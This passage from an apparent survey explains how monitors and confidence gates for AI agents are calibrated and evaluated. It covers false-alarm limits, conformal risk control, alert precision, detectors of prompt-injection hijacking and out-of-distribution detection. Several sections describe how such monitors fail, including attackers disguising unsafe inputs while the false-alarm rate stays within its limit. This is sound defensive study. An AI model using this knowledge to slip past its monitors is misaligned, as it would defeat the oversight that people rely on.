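A monitor that never raises an alert has no false alarms, so it satisfies any limit on them. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a system that warns when an agent is heading for failure, reports 48 runs with thresholds set for a 10% false alarm limit, and in 25 of them the monitor raised no alert on any test case. The risk scores had only a few levels, and successful tasks reached the highest level so often that flagging even that level would have exceeded the limit.

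A team can limit misses instead by applying the rule to unsafe cases. With 99 unsafe calibration cases and a 5% limit on the miss rate, the team can set a threshold that misses at most four of them. The false alarm rate then depends on how well the monitor separates safe cases from unsafe ones. Schirmer and colleagues found a high false alarm rate when they kept the miss rate low. Real unsafe cases are also much harder to collect than safe ones.

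*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to harm itself, for agents that operate mobile apps. It limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. If the limit is 1%, the system chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps this share at or below 1% after the same correction for the next case.

The limit applies to harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the system holds back. If the system holds back half of all actions, up to 2% of those it executes could be harmful without breaking a 1% limit. If only one in 1,000 proposed actions is harmful, executing them all already meets a 1% limit, so with enough calibration cases the rule would let every action run.

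### When unsafe decisions are rare

Monitor A's alerts would be almost all false if only one decision in 1,000 were unsafe, and a limit on the false alarm rate does not prevent this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the formula for alert precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In this formula, π is the share of decisions that are unsafe, d is the detection rate (one minus the miss rate), and f is the false alarm rate.

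Suppose 1 decision in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor detects 90% of unsafe decisions with a 1% false alarm rate. Out of a million decisions, 100 are unsafe, and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, so only 90 of its 10,089 alerts (about 0.9%) are correct.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 unsafe decisions, precision would rise only to 1.0%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000. A team would need about 33,000 independent safe cases to confirm that rate with 95% confidence.

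Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect on detectors of hijacked agents, meaning agents that follow instructions an attacker planted in something they read. One detector had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.879, but at the threshold they set using training data, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. Precision was 0.4% when 0.1% of sessions were attacks.

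The detector's precision also depended on the mix of safe sessions, so a single false alarm rate means little without a description of the safe cases used to measure it. The detector flagged 12% of ordinary safe sessions but 39% of safe sessions that resembled attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the safe sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all of them resembled attacks.

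A detector's precision can look high on a test set only because failures are common there. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% on a set of runs in which 87% were failures. With a 10% false alarm rate and a 63% detection rate, the same detector would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did.

A monitor with low precision can still be worth running. In the million-decision example, reviewers read about 112 alerts for each unsafe decision they catch. At the earlier cost of 5 per review, each catch costs 560. That is well worth paying to prevent a loss of 50,000, but slightly too much to prevent a loss of 500. The calculation assumes that reviewers stay attentive despite the many false alerts.

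### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees need calibration cases that represent later decisions. For the average guarantee, the calibration cases and the next case must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, so the next case could just as well have been one of the 999. Independent draws from one unchanging population meet this condition. Gao notes that the high-probability guarantee also needs the calibration cases to be independent. Fifty-nine near-copies of one task contain little more information than one task, so they cannot support 95% confidence.

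Under distribution shift, a limit set during calibration is no longer guaranteed to hold in live use. Bista and colleagues show that a limit of α loosens to α + ε, where ε here is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. When they calibrated a detector to a 1% limit on one public collection of legitimate emails and tested it on another, the actual rate was 2.1%. The bound is hard to use in advance because a team rarely knows ε before collecting cases from the new conditions.

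Larger failures are possible. In one of Gao's tests, a threshold certified to flag at most 10% of safe cases flagged 18.7% of them. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools agents were using, to imitate a system where every tool is new. The false alarm rate of the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 rose from 19% to 66%, although the threshold stayed the same.

Attackers create a shift that a false alarm limit doesn't reveal. As they learn to disguise unsafe inputs, the monitor misses more and more of them. The false alarm rate stays within its limit because the safe inputs haven't changed.

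Wrong labels can do harm in either direction. Suppose 20 of the 999 "safe" calibration cases are actually unsafe and score very low. They take 20 of the 49 permitted flags, so the threshold flags only 29 of the 979 truly safe cases, or about 3%. The limit holds, but the threshold is lower than it needs to be, and the monitor misses more unsafe cases.

Now suppose that labellers wrongly mark the 51 lowest-scoring of 1,050 safe cases as unsafe and leave them out. The threshold flags 49 of the remaining 999 and would also flag the missing 51, so the true false alarm rate is 100 in 1,050, or 9.5%, almost twice the limit. A similar error occurs without mislabelling if a team takes its safe cases mainly from decisions that the monitor cleared, because those decisions score higher than safe decisions in general.

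The guarantees also hold only on average across all users. A 5% overall false alarm rate could mean a rate of 1% for nine-tenths of users and 41% for the other tenth. Neither Bista and colleagues nor Gao claims any guarantee for subgroups. That would require a separate calibration set for each group.

The team has to finish the monitor before calibrating it. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the scoring model and calibrating it on fresh safe cases before deploying it. Any later change to the model or its prompt requires a new calibration.

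### Careful Judge and thresholds that adapt

Freezing the monitor prevents it from learning from human review. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a system for yes-or-no decisions that keeps learning from reviewers while keeping errors within a fixed limit.

In CARE, an AI model gives an answer and a confidence score. A second model, trained on past differences between human and AI answers, corrects both and applies each correction to similar cases. If the corrected confidence is above a threshold, the answer stands. Otherwise a person decides, and the system can learn from that decision.

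To set the threshold, CARE keeps several copies of the corrected model, each trained on all but one portion of the human-labelled cases. Each copy answers a case from the portion left out of its training. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores the copy's confidence.

For a new decision, CARE takes the copies that agree with the proposed answer and sets the threshold near the top of their mistake scores. It adds a margin if the main model is more confident than those copies. With a 5% error limit, the case goes to a person regardless of its confidence score unless copies with at least 97.5% of the total weight agree with the proposed answer.

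The weights correct for how the system collects its labels. People may mostly review cases the system was unsure about, and those aren't typical of future cases. In the simplest version, each case's weight is inversely proportional to its chance of selection for review. A case with a 10% chance of selection counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be selected.

The threshold changes as the copies learn. When the copies make fewer confident mistakes on old cases, the threshold tends to fall and more decisions go ahead without review. It also varies between decisions, and is lower for kinds of cases where the copies' predictions are stable. New labels can improve the models immediately but join the held-out calibration cases only at periodic checkpoints.

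An experiment tested CARE on 10,000 driving scenarios with a 5% error limit, using a more detailed driving simulation in place of the human reviewer. CARE sent 43.8% of the first 1,000 scenarios to the reviewer and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Over the whole experiment it sent 26.6%, compared with 50.3% for a method that calibrated the AI's original confidence once and did not learn.

At any given time step, the chance of a wrong final decision is guaranteed to be at most the chosen limit. This guarantee holds for any underlying AI model, but it assumes that cases are drawn independently from an unchanging population and that human answers are always correct. It applies only to the average over cases, and it counts approving an unsafe action and blocking a safe one as equally bad.

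The error rate for final decisions includes decisions made by people, so it understates the AI's own error rate. In the driving experiment, 4.36% of final decisions were wrong. All of those errors came from the 73.4% of decisions that the AI made alone, so about 5.9% of the AI's own decisions were wrong. If reviewers also got one in ten of their cases wrong, the overall error rate would be about 7%, even before the system learned from the wrong labels.

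The experiments don't follow the theory exactly. The theory uses separate rules for choosing which cases to learn from and for the safety check, because with a single rule the weights would depend on a threshold that itself depends on the weights. Zhang and colleagues used one rule for both and approximated the weights to save computation. With a 5% limit and eight different hate speech detectors, CARE's average error rates ranged from 3.71% to 5.31%, so at least one slightly exceeded the limit.

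Stricter limits also eliminate most of the reduction in review work. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the limit to 1% in the driving experiment, CARE sent 74.6% of decisions to the reviewer.

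## Experiments on whether confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones

A system can stay within an error limit using any confidence score, but with a poor score it has to send almost every decision to a person. How much work a gate saves depends on how well its score separates right decisions from wrong ones, and only experiments can show that. Alves and Vermeersch compared several kinds of score on the same small model.

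### Six scores for one small model

The model was Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It answered 10,705 test questions. All but 164 came from SQuAD, a collection in which each answer is a phrase in a passage supplied with the question. The rest were multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A program compared the model's answers with reference answers and marked 81% correct.

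The probe described earlier learned from the marks on about 75,000 other answers. Its rivals were:

- Token probability: the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.
- A text-only classifier: a small model that reads the passage, question and answer, but nothing inside Gemma, so it also works with closed models. Alves and Vermeersch trained three, and the table shows the one with the highest coverage at the 95% target.
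- A typed decision model: Laya, which returns a probability for each option in one pass.
- A judge: a separate call in which Gemma grades the answer and writes down a probability that it is correct.
- Stated confidence: a number that Gemma writes along with its answer.

Coverage in the table is the largest share of answers the system can act on while keeping those answers at the target accuracy.

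| Score | Calibration error | AUROC | Coverage at 90% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy | Coverage at 95% on six unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Text-only classifier | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Typed decision model | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Judge | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
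| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the 95% target, the probe lets the system act on 62.1% of answers, and the system's errors on these make up about 3% of all answers. Reviewers get the rest, of which 43% are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

The probe's AUROC is only modestly higher than token probability's (0.88 against 0.80), but its coverage at the 95% target is four times as high. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while coverage at a strict target depends only on the top of it. A few wrong answers among the highest scores are enough to raise the cutoff so far that almost no answers pass.

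Small choices in computing a score can also greatly affect its performance. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged it over the answer alone, but 0.64 when they included the formatting and the explanatory sentence that Gemma wrote after the answer.

The researchers first chose each cutoff on the same answers they used to measure coverage, which could have inflated the results. When they chose it on nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, the probe's coverage barely changed, at 61.9%. But one of the text-only classifiers, with a cutoff chosen for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

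Like the predictive values discussed earlier, these targets are averages and can hide poor answers near the cutoff. Relaxing the probe's target from 95% to 90% releases an additional 23.4% of all answers. An accuracy of 90% among the released answers implies that only about 77% of the added ones are right, which is lower than Gemma's accuracy with no gate. If avoiding one wrong answer is worth ten reviews, a person should review all of the added answers, even though releasing them would meet the 90% target.

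### Why a low calibration error can accompany a useless gate

Stated confidence has a calibration error of 0.07, as low as any in the table, but no confidence cutoff reaches even 90% accuracy. To compute the calibration error, Alves and Vermeersch sorted the answers into ten bins by score, measured the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

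Gemma's stated confidence resembles monitor B in the earlier example. It took only eight distinct values across all the test answers, and almost all the answers had the same value, so a cutoff could hardly separate them.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between a score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), makes it possible to separate the two properties:

Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

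The reliability error is the calibration gap in squared form. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy, so it is high when the score separates good answers from bad ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. Lower Brier scores are better. The probe had a reliability error of 0.07 and a resolution of 0.064, which nearly cancel in the Brier score. For stated confidence, both were close to zero, at 0.006 and 0.012. As a result, the probe and stated confidence had nearly the same Brier score, about the same as giving every answer a score of 0.81.

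Rescaling then pulls them apart. Alves and Vermeersch used Platt scaling, which replaces each score p with

p′ = σ(a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b),

where σ is the same function as in the probe, and a and b are two numbers fitted to marked answers. The probe's calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006, and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09. The calibration error of stated confidence also fell, to 0.009, but its Brier score stayed at 0.15.

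As long as a is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so the cutoff's value changes but AUROC and the coverage available at a given accuracy don't.

The probe's raw score can still mislead people who read it as a probability. The cutoff for 95% accuracy was only 0.53. The probe was underconfident, partly because its training gave extra weight to wrong answers and partly because each training question had only one reference answer, so the program marked answers more strictly. A team that set the cutoff at 0.95 would have sent many good answers to review.

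### New questions, same cutoff

On six question-answering datasets not used in training, Gemma's accuracy fell to 65%. The probe still ranked the pooled answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, but its coverage at the 95% target fell to 20.7%. That figure is optimistic because Alves and Vermeersch chose the new cutoff knowing whether the new answers were correct, which a team in live use usually wouldn't know.

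With the cutoff fixed at 0.5, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%, so the error rate more than doubled. On one dataset, accepted answers were only 75% accurate. On another, they were 89% accurate, but the gate held back 79% of the right answers.

Gemma made more mistakes and the scores shifted at the same time, so the experiment can't separate these effects. The ranking transferred much better than the cutoff did, which is a good reason to check for unfamiliar inputs before relying on an old cutoff.

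### Repeated answers to radiology questions

Alves and Vermeersch left out scores based on agreement among repeated answers because computing them requires running the model many times. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* tests this kind of score on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Thirty-four models with public weights answered the questions in six settings, which differed in the reference material the models received.

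Before any model ran, a radiologist marked the answer options. A wrong answer counts as "high-risk" if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. It counts as "unsafe" if it directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The label "high-stake" is not limited to wrong answers.

The confidence score is the entropy measure described earlier, usually from 20 replies. A question with four options has five possible outcomes, because a reply may also be unusable, so the score is

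1 − H / ln 5, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and pᵢ is the share of replies with outcome i. If 19 of the 20 replies agree, the score is 0.88. If 18 agree and the other two pick one alternative, it is just under 0.80. The study counts 0.80 or more as high confidence, so a four-option answer has to come out the same at least 19 times in 20.

| Reference material | Confidence when correct | When high-risk | When unsafe |
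|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| Radiologist's explanation plus one distracting sentence | 98.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Report from a multi-step search | 96.8% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 91.6% | 81.4% | 79.7% |

Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 94.1% with the radiologist's explanation and no distracting sentence, and harmful errors became much rarer. But average confidence in the remaining high-risk and unsafe answers was still above 80%.

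With no reference material, 12.0% of answers were high-risk errors, and 8.0% were high-risk errors with a confidence score of 0.80 or more. If a hospital labelled every answer with such a score as safe, about two-thirds of the high-risk errors would carry that label. With the multi-step search, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but 8.0% of answers were still high-risk errors above the cutoff.

Repeating a question measures how stable a model's answer is, but a firm misconception also produces stable answers. Asking other models may not help either. On one question, all 34 models were wrong, and 33 chose a high-risk option. When the researchers combined models in groups of three without reference material, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions.

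A safe label therefore needs separate information about what an error would do, which could come from the probes for stakes covered in a later section. This will reduce coverage. In RadSaFE-200, 138 of the 200 questions have at least one high-risk option, so sending all of those to a clinician would leave the software with 31% of the questions.

The exact rates are uncertain because a second radiologist, who labelled the options independently, agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels and 79.4% of the unsafe ones. The averages in the table also don't show how well confidence ranks the answers. A gap of seven points could still be useful if nearly all correct answers scored exactly 1. The researchers treat a gap of less than 30 points as too small for a filter, but that threshold is a judgement, and the two-thirds figure is better evidence against the 0.80 cutoff.

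### When a typed decision model follows the wrong words

With a typed decision model such as Laya, the caller gives each option a short label and a written definition. For a support ticket, the label might be "escalate" and the definition might cover customers on a certain plan who want a refund. The rule is in the definition, so the label should be only a name.

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* tests this by giving each option another option's label while keeping its definition the same. On 833 cases from three public datasets, one Laya model's accuracy fell from 85% to 14%, and the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.24, the reversal described earlier. Average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34, so a team watching the average might not notice the problem. Two other Laya models had the same reversal, with AUROCs of 0.19 and 0.29.

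The cause was the layout of the input. Laya's software writes the label in front of the definition, so the model reads both. A similar model called VON reads only the definitions, and its AUROC was 0.81 with either set of labels. The researchers then changed each model's input without retraining it. Removing the labels from Laya's input raised its accuracy under the contradictory labels to 81%, and adding labels to VON's input lowered its accuracy under those labels from 85% to 23%.

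The 0.24 figure comes from a stress test, since few developers would deliberately attach a label to the wrong definition. But ordinary labels can also lower accuracy. On 3,500 artificial support-ticket cases, Laya's accuracy was 74% with the labels "escalate" and "hold", and 89% with "A" and "B".

The proposed check is to ask the question a second time with neutral labels and flag the decision if the two answers differ. On the support tickets, this flagged 19% of Laya's decisions, and 90% of those were wrong. It missed 34% of the wrong decisions and flagged about 3% of the right ones. Of the unflagged decisions, 89% were right. The check requires one extra call per decision and no training.

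This is a good result for a check that takes so little compute, but the researchers measured it with ordinary labels, not the contradictory ones that reversed the confidence ranking. Alert precision also depends on how often Laya is wrong, and 26% of its original decisions were. If only 1% were wrong and the other rates stayed the same, precision would be about 20%. Where neutral labels are acceptable, using them from the start gives the same accuracy without holding any decisions back.

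The check also finds only errors that depend on the labels. It flagged none of VON's decisions, although 15% of them were wrong. It is unlikely to help with negation either. When the researchers put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, the right answers reversed but the models' probabilities hardly changed, and VON's accuracy fell from 74% to 26%.

### What the confidence field contains

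Software that runs these models often returns a separate number called "confidence". *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) examined seven typed decision models running on Ollama, a program for running models locally. The confidence value came from a formula applied to the option probabilities, so it was not an independent estimate, and the formula changed between two minor versions of Ollama.

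For option probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the older version of the software returned a confidence score of 0.632 and the newer version returned 0.844. With a cutoff of 0.80, updating the software would have changed the outcome from review to automatic approval, even though the model and the case were the same.

The newer formula is

confidence = (highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

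where K is the number of options. For a fixed K it ranks decisions exactly as the highest probability does, so it adds no information. It becomes misleading when a team merges options afterwards. If the probabilities are 0.40 for "yes" and 0.30 for each of two kinds of "no", the merged "no" has a probability of 0.60, but the confidence field still shows 0.10. On a dataset that required such a merger, the field ranked errors worse than the merged probability did for all seven models.

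Delaunay also found that asking two questions in one request could change the answers. One model changed 15.2% of its answers to multiple-option questions when a yes-or-no question accompanied them, while other models changed hardly any. A confidence cutoff chosen on single questions may therefore not suit combined ones.

The wording of a question can matter even more. Asked whether patients in 300 invented emergency notes needed "immediate care", a four-billion-parameter model answered yes for all the life-threatening cases and all the merely urgent ones. Only the life-threatening cases should have received a yes, so its accuracy was 67%. When Delaunay spelled out that urgent cases did not count, the model stopped answering yes for them, accuracy rose to 89%, and calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.07. But if the model still answered no for every non-urgent patient, the remaining errors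 were all missed emergencies, about 34 of 100, where it had missed none before. Accuracy and calibration can therefore both improve while the miss rate gets much worse.

### Scoring a closed agent with a second model

Many commercial agents run on closed models, whose internal activations and token probabilities are unavailable. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, have a second, open model read the agent's context, the description of its tools and the action it proposes. They then use the second model's own token probabilities to score the action in several ways:

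- Verdict: the probability that the second model gives to "yes" when asked whether the action is correct.
- Likelihood: how probable the second model finds the values the agent filled in, such as a date or an amount.
- Likelihood gain: the log-probability of those values given the whole context, minus their log-probability when the user's request is left out.
- Tool choice: whether the second model prefers the agent's tool to similar ones.

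The subtraction in the third method keeps a value from scoring highly just because it is common. If a customer asks for a $45 refund and the agent enters 45, that value is far more likely with the request than without it, while a default value may be likely with or without the request.

Zhao and colleagues measured one open model's confidence in two ways, using a number the model wrote and the probability it assigned to the "yes" token. AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher with the token probability on five of six datasets. Because only the scoring method changed, the written number must lose information that the model's probabilities contain. This agrees with the results for Gemma, a model one-sixteenth the size.

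The verdict's advantage over the closed agent's own stated confidence was much smaller. Its AUROC was higher by 0.022 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043) over 2,439 actions from five datasets. The gap was much wider, 0.825 against 0.598, on 139 solutions to hard programming problems, but there the second model was a large one instead of the cheap model the method normally uses. For three other agents, which ran on open-weight models, likelihood gain beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28 on calls where the main risk is a wrong value.

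Agreement among repeated answers was poor at separating right calls from wrong ones for the closed agents, because 94% to 96% of their repeated calls were identical. Agreement among five calls had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, while scores from the second model reached 0.72 to 0.77. For two open agents whose answers varied more, agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81, and the second model had no clear advantage.

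No single method worked for every kind of task. When a user had left out a required detail, the verdict was close to guessing, at 0.517. Likelihood was sometimes higher for wrong actions than for right ones, because the most natural-looking action was wrong. Zhao and colleagues recommend averaging the methods after using labelled cases to check whether a high score on each method indicates a right or a wrong decision. This average was never more than 0.019 below the best method for a given kind of task, whereas a single method could fall short by 0.17 or more.

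Using the scores to decide which calls to review helped, but by uneven amounts. Acting only on the higher-scoring half of calls raised accuracy among them by 5 percentage points on one dataset of natural errors and by 16 on another. In tasks with one planted error, checking only the lowest-scoring call led to a repair 92% of the time on one dataset and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% when checking a random call.

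Zhao and colleagues also showed the score to the agent. On 193 command-line tasks, success rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, and the real scores did better than random numbers. On app-based coding tasks, success rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but random numbers worked just as well. Failed code there usually produced an error message, so the agent already had the information it needed, and the number may only have prompted it to look again.

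Scoring takes fairly little time and compute. A second model with 14 billion parameters took 123 to 159 milliseconds per call on one graphics processor, although the verdict works better with a larger model. The team also has to host the scoring model. Zhao and colleagues hide the delay by scoring the call while it runs, but the gate can stop a refund or deletion only if the action waits for its score. Their design also lets a call proceed if scoring takes too long, which would be a poor default for irreversible actions.

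### From small models to frontier agents

The coverage figures for Gemma are unlikely to carry over to a frontier agent, an agent built on one of the most capable models. Gemma was wrong 19% of the time. An agent that is right 97% of the time meets a 95% target without a gate, so its gate has to find rarer errors at a stricter target. A probe would have fewer errors to learn from, a limitation that Alves and Vermeersch acknowledge. Collecting 1,000 wrong answers takes about 5,300 questions at Gemma's error rate and 100,000 if 1% of answers are wrong.

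Stated confidence may improve with better models, at least on some tasks. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.57. When Zhao and colleagues tested closed agents, the AUROC reached 0.79 on one set of app-based tasks, but only 0.60 on hard programming problems and 0.53 on requests missing a required detail. Gemma's result doesn't rule out useful confidence reports from other models, but the weak result on hard code is a reason to test stated confidence on the most difficult work an agent does.

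The probe's lead is also specific to questions like SQuAD's, whose answers appear in a passage the model has just read. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 and the judge's was 0.66, but there were too few answers to tell which was better. Whether an agent's action is correct may depend on facts outside its context, such as whether a colleague still needs a branch, and a second model reading the same context has no access to them either. Zhao and colleagues limit their claims to actions whose correctness can be judged by reading them.

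Nearly all of these experiments score only correctness. The main exception, RadSaFE-200, also records harm. Alves and Vermeersch suggest training the same probe on safety labels but did not test this.

The limits of rescaling confidence scores are mathematical, so they apply to models of any size. To check whether the other results hold for its own agent, a team needs actions from that agent marked right or wrong.

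## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar inputs

The Gemma probe's fixed cutoff let through more errors on question sets absent from the probe's training data. A monitor could label such cases unknown if it could detect that they are unfamiliar. Detecting this is difficult because most confidence scores measure ambiguity, not novelty, so an input unlike anything in the training data can get a very high score.

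### How a novel input gets a high score

A classifier with one variable is enough to show the problem. Suppose a model sorts lumps into benign and malignant using a single measurement x, and gives the probability of malignancy as

p = σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

All the training cases lie between −4 and 4. A lump at x = 0 is on the boundary and scores 0.5, so any sensible threshold sends it to a doctor. A lump at x = 2 scores 0.88, and one at x = 20 scores 0.999999998. The measurement of 20 is far outside the training range and may well be a typing error, but it scores higher than any training case. The score depends only on which side of the boundary a case is on and how far away it is, and that distance keeps growing outside the training data.

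*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a similar result for a large class of neural networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a linear formula in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters one region and stays there. Except in rare cases, the class scores then grow at different rates, and the probability the network assigns to the fastest-growing class approaches 1.

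The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the noise images. Training the network to be unsure about noise cut this share to 3.4%, but a network trained on house numbers was still more than 95% confident about 50.2% of the noise images after the same training.

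### Three families of detector

Researchers call unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution, or OOD. The simplest detector flags an input if the largest class probability is low. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed this in a 2017 conference paper as a baseline for later methods, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as still highly competitive. The detector catches novel inputs that fall near a boundary, but it would not flag the lump at x = 20.

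A second family measures distance from the training data. The detector runs the training cases through the network and records their features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. It then calculates the average features μ_c of each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. For a new input with features z, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

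d = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training cases vary little. A large d triggers an alert. With x itself as the only feature, this method would flag the lump at 20.

The third family uses disagreement among several models trained separately on the same task. If H is entropy, the measure of scatter used earlier for repeated answers, then

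disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Suppose one model gives a 100% probability that an image shows a cat, and another gives a 100% probability that it shows a dog. Their average prediction is 50/50, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each model's own entropy is 0, so disagreement, the difference between the two, is 0.69. If both models predict 50/50, the average is the same but disagreement is 0. The measure can therefore distinguish a lack of knowledge from ambiguity. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the standard view that OOD detection requires accurate estimates of this lack of knowledge, known as epistemic uncertainty.

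Disagreement between classifiers can still fail to reveal an unfamiliar input. Several one-variable classifiers trained on the lumps would probably all give the lump at 20 a score close to 1.

### Benchmark results

The usual test sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. The test then measures the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get no alert and would be 95% if the detector guessed at random.

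*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the best detector's result for one classifier on each of five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO, a set checked for familiar classes | 16.9% | 0.967 |
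| Textures | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| IN1k-OOD, the hardest earlier set | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 0.842 |

Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its classes. One image, originally labelled an electric ray, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Across eight classifiers, the lowest miss rate was 64.4%. These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken them for familiar classes, so 64% is not typical. But the results in the rows for easier sets are somewhat optimistic, since each uses the detector that did best on that set, whereas a team would have to choose one in advance.

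If only 1% of inputs were unfamiliar, most alerts would still be false. Precision would be about 17% for the plants and 7% for Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Images that differ more from the training data aren't always easier to detect. *AOE* (2026) reports results on a standard benchmark for detection using the largest class probability. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this method missed 48% of similar images and 32% of very different ones. For one trained on CIFAR-100, it missed 55% of similar images and 59% of very different ones.

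Choosing a detector from published rankings is risky too. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently, and found that none was best on all of them. Detection declined slightly as classification accuracy rose above about 76%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports that feature distance had the best average over 17 domains but failed badly on ImageNet.

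One way to improve a detector is to train it on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, found that much of the apparent gain disappears when the unfamiliar inputs come from a new source, because the detector has largely learned to recognise particular datasets. A linear detector for ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.989 when its training and test examples came from the same unfamiliar dataset. Training it on unfamiliar datasets other than the test dataset lowered its AUROC to 0.917. For CIFAR-100, the same change lowered AUROC from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 of a simple score that used no unfamiliar examples.

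Benchmarks can contain errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one whose "unfamiliar" images included a class the model had been trained on. Correcting this raised AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't solve the problem of recognising unfamiliar inputs, because training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else. The largest class probability shows whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and feature distance shows whether an input's features are unusual, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different source.

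In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. When the network was then tested on images of dogs, feature distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

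Familiar images can also produce low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier rightly spreads its probability across several labels. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three sets of unfamiliar images, detection based on the largest class probability missed 66.5% of the unfamiliar images on average.

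Bayes' rule shows what is missing. The odds that an input x is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar).

Familiar data can at best provide the denominator of this ratio, because the numerator depends on what kinds of unfamiliar input will turn up. When Li and colleagues selected the features most useful for detecting one unfamiliar dataset, they detected that dataset better but others worse.

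They also tested common remedies. Disagreement among models shrinks as they train on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. An "anything else" class works only for inputs that resemble its examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Larger models helped but did not eliminate the gap.

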